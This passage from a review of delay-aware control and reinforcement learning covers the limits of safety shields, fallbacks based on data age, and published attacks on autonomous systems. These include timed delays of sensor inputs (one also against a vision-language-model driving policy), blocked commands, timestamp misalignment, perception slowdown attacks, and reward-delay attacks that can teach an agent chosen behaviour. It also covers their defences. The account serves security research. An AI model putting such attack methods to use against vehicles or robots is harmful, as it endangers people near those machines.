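However, this method handles delay in the machine's own behaviour, as when material that left a reactor earlier flows back into it. The controller still receives the current state, so the method does not address late sensing. The guarantee also requires a known delay, polynomial equations and an upper limit on the disturbances. It no longer holds if the designer underestimates that limit, which the computation may not reveal, or if the system leaves the region of states that the designer specified.

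### How far the guarantees reach

Every guarantee above depends on an assumed maximum delay or prediction error, and real delays often have long tails. On the miniature car described earlier, half of the images led to a motor command within about 60 ms, but the slowest took 308 ms. A shield designed for delays of up to 60 ms would have no guarantee for half of the images. One designed for 308 ms would cover every recorded image, but would always treat the car's information as about five times older than usual. The recording alone also can't establish the maximum delay, because the next drive may be slower.

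The model is the other weak point. Cano Córdoba lists the need for a deterministic model as a limitation and concludes that the method is not ready for use in current technology. If the real world enters a state that the model treats as unreachable, the shield's behaviour is undefined. Learning the model from data helps only partly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates ranges for the transition probabilities from samples, and its shield is, with high confidence, safe for the worst probabilities in those ranges. More samples narrow the ranges and allow higher returns. However, the method applies to MDPs, where the shield always has the current state.

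Shields for partial observability are closer to the delayed case because they track the set of states the agent might be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that such a shield can fail if the model's graph of possible transitions differs from the real one. A missing transition, such as when a pedestrian can run but the model only lets them walk, is more serious than wrong probabilities.

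Barrier functions need much less computation, but finding a suitable h is generally difficult, and a poor choice can create new dangers. Two limits, such as a minimum distance and a maximum braking force, may together leave no permitted action. Kiss and colleagues derive a condition that rules this out. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) shows that a filter can protect the chosen margin while causing another part of the state to grow without limit.

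Less strict safety methods can recover some performance. Cano Córdoba also built a probabilistic shield for a car that parks itself. It overrides the policy only when the chance of a collision exceeds a threshold, so the car does not brake for very unlikely events. A designer can also penalise safety violations during training, for example when a car in a convoy gets too close to the next one. This teaches the policy to avoid danger but does not block unsafe actions. Alves Neto therefore recommends combining a delay-aware policy with a safety filter or a backup controller. The policy then handles ordinary delays efficiently, and the filter intervenes less often.

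### When the data are too old

If a measurement is older than the assumed maximum, the shield no longer has a valid answer, and the machine needs a fallback, such as waiting for new data or stopping. Karamzade and colleagues tested waiting on their four simulated robot arm tasks, using an agent that sent zero commands until a new image arrived. The table compares its share of successful episodes with that of an agent that treated the latest image as current, for delays of 0 to 5 steps and of about 10 steps. The tests with longer delays also had noise in the actions.

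| Task | Waiting, 0–5 steps | Latest image, 0–5 steps | Waiting, about 10 steps | Latest image, about 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 0% | 99% | 0% | 45% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Slide a plate | 0% | 65% | 0% | 43% |
| Reach a point | 64% | 100% | 0% | 78% |

Waiting failed mainly because each episode lasted only 50 steps, which allows only about five informed decisions when the delay is about 10 steps. The experiment therefore measures the time lost to waiting. It provides no evidence about accidents, since the arm usually stays where it is when it receives no commands.

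Waiting is dangerous when the situation gets worse without any action. A car that stays at 10 m/s for half a second loses 5 m of the distance it has left to stop, and a balancing robot that does nothing falls over. In the grid game, a robot that stands still will eventually be in the child's way, so standing still is not safe. In the crosswalk test, any car at or below 2 m/s counts as safe, so braking is a valid fallback if it starts early enough.

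Braking can also come too late. Karamzade and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose fastest sensor detects an obstacle before data from the other sensors arrive. If the obstacle is very close, the vehicle cannot wait for the other data and may not be able to stop, so it might have to swerve without knowing exactly what is beside it. A hard stop can also cause a collision with the vehicle behind.

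The fallback therefore has to begin while it can still succeed, which sets a limit on the age of the data. For the car and pedestrian, let D be the distance at the last reading, v the car's speed, a its braking and w the pedestrian's speed. Ignoring any steps the pedestrian takes during braking, the car must start to brake before the reading reaches an age of

(D − v²/(2a)) / (v + w).

With a = 2 m/s² and w = 2 m/s, the limits are as follows.

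| Distance at the last reading | Age limit at 10 m/s | Age limit at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.4 s | 3.4 s |
| 43 m | 1.5 s | 5.3 s |
| 60 m | 2.9 s | 7.7 s |

A fixed limit of one second would be too long for a car at 10 m/s with a pedestrian 30 m away, and unnecessarily strict in the other five cases. Recalculating the limit at every step and slowing down gradually as the data age is better. At 30 m, halving the speed extends the limit from 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, although slowing down takes time and distance. A buffer of planned actions can serve the same purpose if each plan ends in a safe stop, so that the machine stops by itself when no newer plan arrives.

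An age limit works only if the controller can measure how old its observations are. A camera that keeps sending the same frozen image with new timestamps never triggers the limit. A stability margin like Ingenuity's also protects against errors that the controller cannot detect.

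## Attacks that make information late or absent

Ingenuity's false timestamps came from a glitch, but an attacker could cause the same failure deliberately. Much of the research on attacks against learned systems deals with false data, such as an image altered so that the software overlooks a car. An attacker who controls timing can instead delay genuine sensor readings, which pass checks for altered or implausible data.

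Attackers have three main ways to make information late or absent. They can block or delay network messages, give perception software (the programs that find objects in sensor data) inputs that take far longer to process, or delay an agent's rewards while it is still learning.

### Blocking and delaying messages

The review *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) noted that very few studies had treated missing observations in reinforcement learning as a security problem. Studies of attacks that block or delay a trained policy's observations still appear to be rare, and the two closest ones, both from autumn 2026, ran in simulation.

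In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) attacked policies that drive a car in the CARLA simulator. Each policy received a camera image and a set of numbers that included the car's speed. The attack replaced one of these two inputs with its value from 10 control steps earlier, in at most 30 of an episode's 50 steps. A separate network learned when to do this and which input to replace. It received the policy's observations and chosen action, but not the policy's parameters, and was rewarded for causing collisions. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

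| Policy | No attack | One old input, random steps | Both inputs old, random steps | Altered data | One old input, chosen steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 35.6 |
| SAC | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| DARRL | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

The random attacks also used almost all of their 30 steps, so the choice of moment and input explains most of the difference. The effect was even clearer for a driving policy built on a vision-language model, which collided in at most 2 percent of episodes when delays were random and in 62 percent when the attacker chose them.

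The timing of an attack matters because an old reading does no harm when nothing has changed. If a car has driven at 5 m/s for the last 10 steps, its old speed reading is still correct. If it has just braked from 10 m/s to 2 m/s, the old reading is five times its true speed. In Xiong and Chang's bound, an old reading changes the policy's action by at most L times the difference between the old and current readings, where L measures how sensitive the policy is to changes in its input.

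Xiong and Chang also report that their attack delayed fewer steps than the others, but this is partly because collisions end episodes early. DARRL, which is designed to withstand altered observations, did no better than SAC against timed delay. This may not have been a fair test of DARRL, because they state that they trained every policy on clean observations. None of the policies trained with delay, so the study does not show how well a delay-aware policy would resist the attack.

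Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, blocked commands instead of observations. While the link is blocked, the machine keeps applying the last command it received. Let V be a score for how far the system is from its target, V₀ its value at the start and V_crit the value at which the system leaves its safe region. If one blocked step can multiply V by at most G², a crash takes at least

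log(V_crit / V₀) / (2 log G)

blocked steps. For their pendulum, G is 1.22 and V has to grow about 27-fold, which takes at least 9 steps, or 0.45 seconds. In simulation, 30 blocked steps in a row were needed to crash 95 percent of runs. However, the proof assumes that the machine holds the command that would keep it at rest at its target. Any other command can push it away faster, so a designer should not treat 9 steps as a guaranteed margin.

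In this analysis, blocking is most dangerous when it is continuous, because every command that gets through lets the controller reduce the error. In simulations against a classical controller that sent a command at every step, bursts of four blocked steps with gaps between them crashed the pendulum in 3 percent of runs and never crashed a pole on a cart. A trained attacker crashed both in every run, mostly by blocking continuously.

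Haroon and colleagues also attacked learned controllers that choose how long to wait before sending the next command, which reduces radio traffic. On the cart, the attacker had to block the link for an average of 0.32 to 0.55 seconds to crash these controllers, compared with 0.88 seconds for the classical controller. In one run, the attacker did nothing for about a quarter of a second while the pole drifted, then blocked the link until the pole fell. On a simulated drone, two of the three learned controllers withstood more blocking than the classical one, so sending commands less often does not always make a controller easier to crash.

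An attacker can also create a delay inside a car by changing a timestamp. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) studies software that combines camera images with scans from a LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The software pairs an image with a scan if their timestamps are close enough, so a false timestamp makes it pair a genuine image with a genuine scan from another moment.

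Shahriar and colleagues showed that an attacker could delay sensor data on a test network with automotive hardware. Delaying LiDAR data by a single frame, typically 50 to 100 ms, reduced car detection accuracy by up to 88.5 percent. Delaying camera data by three frames reduced car tracking accuracy by 73 percent. In simulations with the driving software Autoware, the attack caused collisions and unnecessary braking.

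### Making perception slow

A delay can also start inside the perception software. Many attacks in the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) use an input of normal size that makes some stage of the program process far more items than usual. For example, an object detector proposes many candidate boxes, then compares them in pairs to remove duplicates. With 100 candidates there are up to 4,950 pairs, and with 10,000 there are up to about 50 million. These attacks alter data in order to delay the result.

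*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) attacks cooperative perception, in which cars exchange processed sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. A car the attacker controls sends altered data that make the receiving car's software propose large numbers of objects that do not exist. The table shows the average processing time per frame, in seconds, for four perception programs. The RTX 2080 Super is the graphics card in the group's test vehicle.

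| Program | RTX 2080 Super, normal | RTX 2080 Super, attacked | RTX 4090, normal | RTX 4090, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.039 | 2.98 | 0.018 | 1.29 |
| CoAlign | 0.050 | 4.08 | 0.021 | 1.73 |
| V2VAM | 0.042 | 1.01 | 0.023 | 0.48 |
| Where2comm | 0.051 | 2.25 | 0.026 | 1.04 |

The paper's headline result, a more than 90-fold increase in processing time to over 3 seconds per frame, matches its result for CoAlign on the vehicle's computer. The attack succeeded there on every frame, meaning that each took longer than 1.5 seconds to process. Three seconds exceeds all three age limits in the previous section for a car at 10 m/s. However, the computer processed recorded data from a simulator, so the test does not show what a moving car would do. The attacker also needs full knowledge of the victim's perception program.

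In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a projector to cast patterns onto surfaces around the road, which made camera software report phantom objects. The attack mainly targeted the tracker, which follows each object from one image to the next. Detectors usually limit the number of objects per image, but a tracker keeps lost objects in memory for a while, so phantoms from successive images accumulate. With a limit of 300 objects per image and a memory of 30 images, the tracker could hold up to 9,000 objects.

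The delay averaged 2.5 seconds across several perception systems, scenes and computers. In driving simulators, the attack had dangerous effects in an average of 97 percent of cases. Gu and colleagues list this second figure as a collision rate, but Ma and colleagues' average also seems to include ignored stop signs. In the same comparison, earlier attacks never affected the driving. SlowTrack, one of those attacks, had caused crashes in about 95 percent of its own simulated tests, where it could alter the image digitally. Attacks that work on digital images can therefore fail when the attacker can change only part of the real scene.

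A large slowdown in one stage does not always make the car late. If a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack slows it by a factor A, the whole program slows by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1).

SlowTrack slowed tracking 454-fold but the whole camera pipeline only 28-fold, which is consistent with tracking normally taking about 6 percent of the pipeline's running time. If such a pipeline normally takes 50 ms and has a deadline of 100 ms, an attack must slow tracking about 18-fold before the pipeline misses its deadline.

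Gu and colleagues also describe an independent test of four published attacks on the box-comparison stage. The attacks did not work on other versions or sizes of the same detector. When a graphics card did the comparisons, the attacks could not raise the number of candidates enough to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 ms. The test did not cover CP-FREEZER or SlowPerception, but it suggests that a published slowdown may apply only to the exact software and hardware tested.

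### Delaying rewards during training

Delaying rewards harms an agent only while it is learning. In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) assumed that an attacker controls the scheduler, the program that decides when each computation runs. The attacker can read the learner's memory and hold back rewards for up to 8 steps, but cannot change their values. The delays cause the learner, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, to store rewards with the wrong states and actions.

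Sarkar and colleagues tested this on the video games Pong and Breakout. Under attack, the agent ended with about −21 points in Pong, the worst possible score, and close to zero in Breakout. Shuffling the rewards at random or delaying them all by 8 steps worked about as well as a cleverer strategy. A network that had already learned to play lost its skill when it continued training under attack. By choosing rewards more carefully, the attacker could also teach the agent a particular behaviour, such as standing still in certain situations.

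These results seem to conflict with those of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, who found that rewards could arrive dozens of steps late with little harm. The type of reward may explain the difference. A walking robot's reward changes little from one step to the next, so a reward from 8 steps ago is still roughly right. In Pong, a point is a single event, so a delay credits it to the wrong moment. The two studies also used different algorithms.

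Sarkar and colleagues found that securely timestamping rewards and rejecting any that arrive out of order was not enough to stop the attack. The attacker could still drop rewards or delay them without changing their order, and the final Pong score was about −20. For example, the rewards for steps 1, 2 and 3 could be recorded in order as the rewards for steps 4, 5 and 6, so that each is matched to the wrong step.

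The experiment therefore shows that checking the order is insufficient, but secure timestamps may still be useful. A learner could use them to match late rewards to the steps that earned them, as Sintes and colleagues do, and discard steps whose reward never arrives. Sarkar and colleagues did not test this approach against an attacker.

### Defences and their limits

An authenticated timestamp carries a cryptographic code that reveals any change made in transit. Shahriar and colleagues point out that the protocol that synchronises clocks in many cars has no such protection, and that common robot software does not verify senders by default. Authentication cannot stop an attacker from holding back a message, but it lets the controller work out the message's true age and then predict the present state or slow down. An attacker who controls the sensor's own computer can still authenticate a false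 time. Attackers can also delay genuine synchronisation messages, which shifts the receiver's clock without altering any message.

Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work entering a stage from limits on the results leaving it. Only a limit on the input reduces the stage's own computation. A detector that compares 10,000 boxes and then reports the best 300 has still made all the comparisons. TrackShield, a defence that restricts how many objects enter the tracker's matching step, cut tracking time under the SlowTrack attack from 140 ms to 6 ms and the share of deadlines missed from 100 to 0.7 percent.

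TrackShield did not restore tracking accuracy. Another tracker compares the appearance of objects before the protected step, and that comparison still took almost 11 seconds. Wang, Song and colleagues found that limiting the number of candidate boxes in cooperative perception still left a slowdown of up to 20-fold. A low limit may also discard real objects on a crowded street. Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to protect a whole pipeline.

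Defences against false data can make delay worse. ROBOSAC, which identifies malicious cars by running the perception program repeatedly, restored detection accuracy under CP-FREEZER but raised the slowdown of AttFusion from 81-fold to 778-fold. After training on attacked data, most of the programs stopped detecting anything, and the one that still worked remained almost 19 times slower under attack.

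A hard time limit avoids these problems by stopping the computation and treating its result as a lost observation. In cooperative perception, the car could then rely on its own sensors. Wang, Song and colleagues expect a car to do this when its radio link is jammed, so that it can still perceive its surroundings, but over a shorter range. The car's own detection would have to run separately so that the slow computation could not delay it.

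Redundant sensors help only if the software can use one without the other. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, object detection relied so heavily on LiDAR that a current camera image did not make up for an old scan. Xiong and Chang's driving policies also had one current input at every attacked step but crashed more often.

Detectors for unusual delay must tolerate ordinary variation, so an attacker can evade them by keeping each delay within the tolerated range. Many existing checks look for implausible objects or movements, which a genuine old scan does not contain. Comparing the sensors is more promising, because moving objects in an old scan lag behind their positions in the image. This comparison reveals little when the scene is still, but an old scan does little harm then.

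Training with random delay or loss, as Wikman and colleagues do with ACDA, prepares a policy for conditions that occur by chance. If a link loses 10 percent of messages independently, the probability of losing a given run of 20 messages is 10⁻²⁰. An attacker who can block 20 messages in a 200-step task can block them all in a row, and in a system where errors grow by 20 percent per step, an error would grow 38-fold during that time. Keeping the arrival rate above the critical value does not prevent this, because that value assumes random losses. Haroon and colleagues propose training the controller and the attacker against each other, but have not yet tried it.

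A shield designed for delayed measurements keeps its safety guarantee under attack if its model is correct, the attacker stays within the assumed maximum delay, and the attacker cannot forge timestamps. An attacker who exceeds that maximum forces the machine to use its fallback. If a car's fallback is to stop, the attacker will find it harder to cause a collision but can stop the car whenever they choose.
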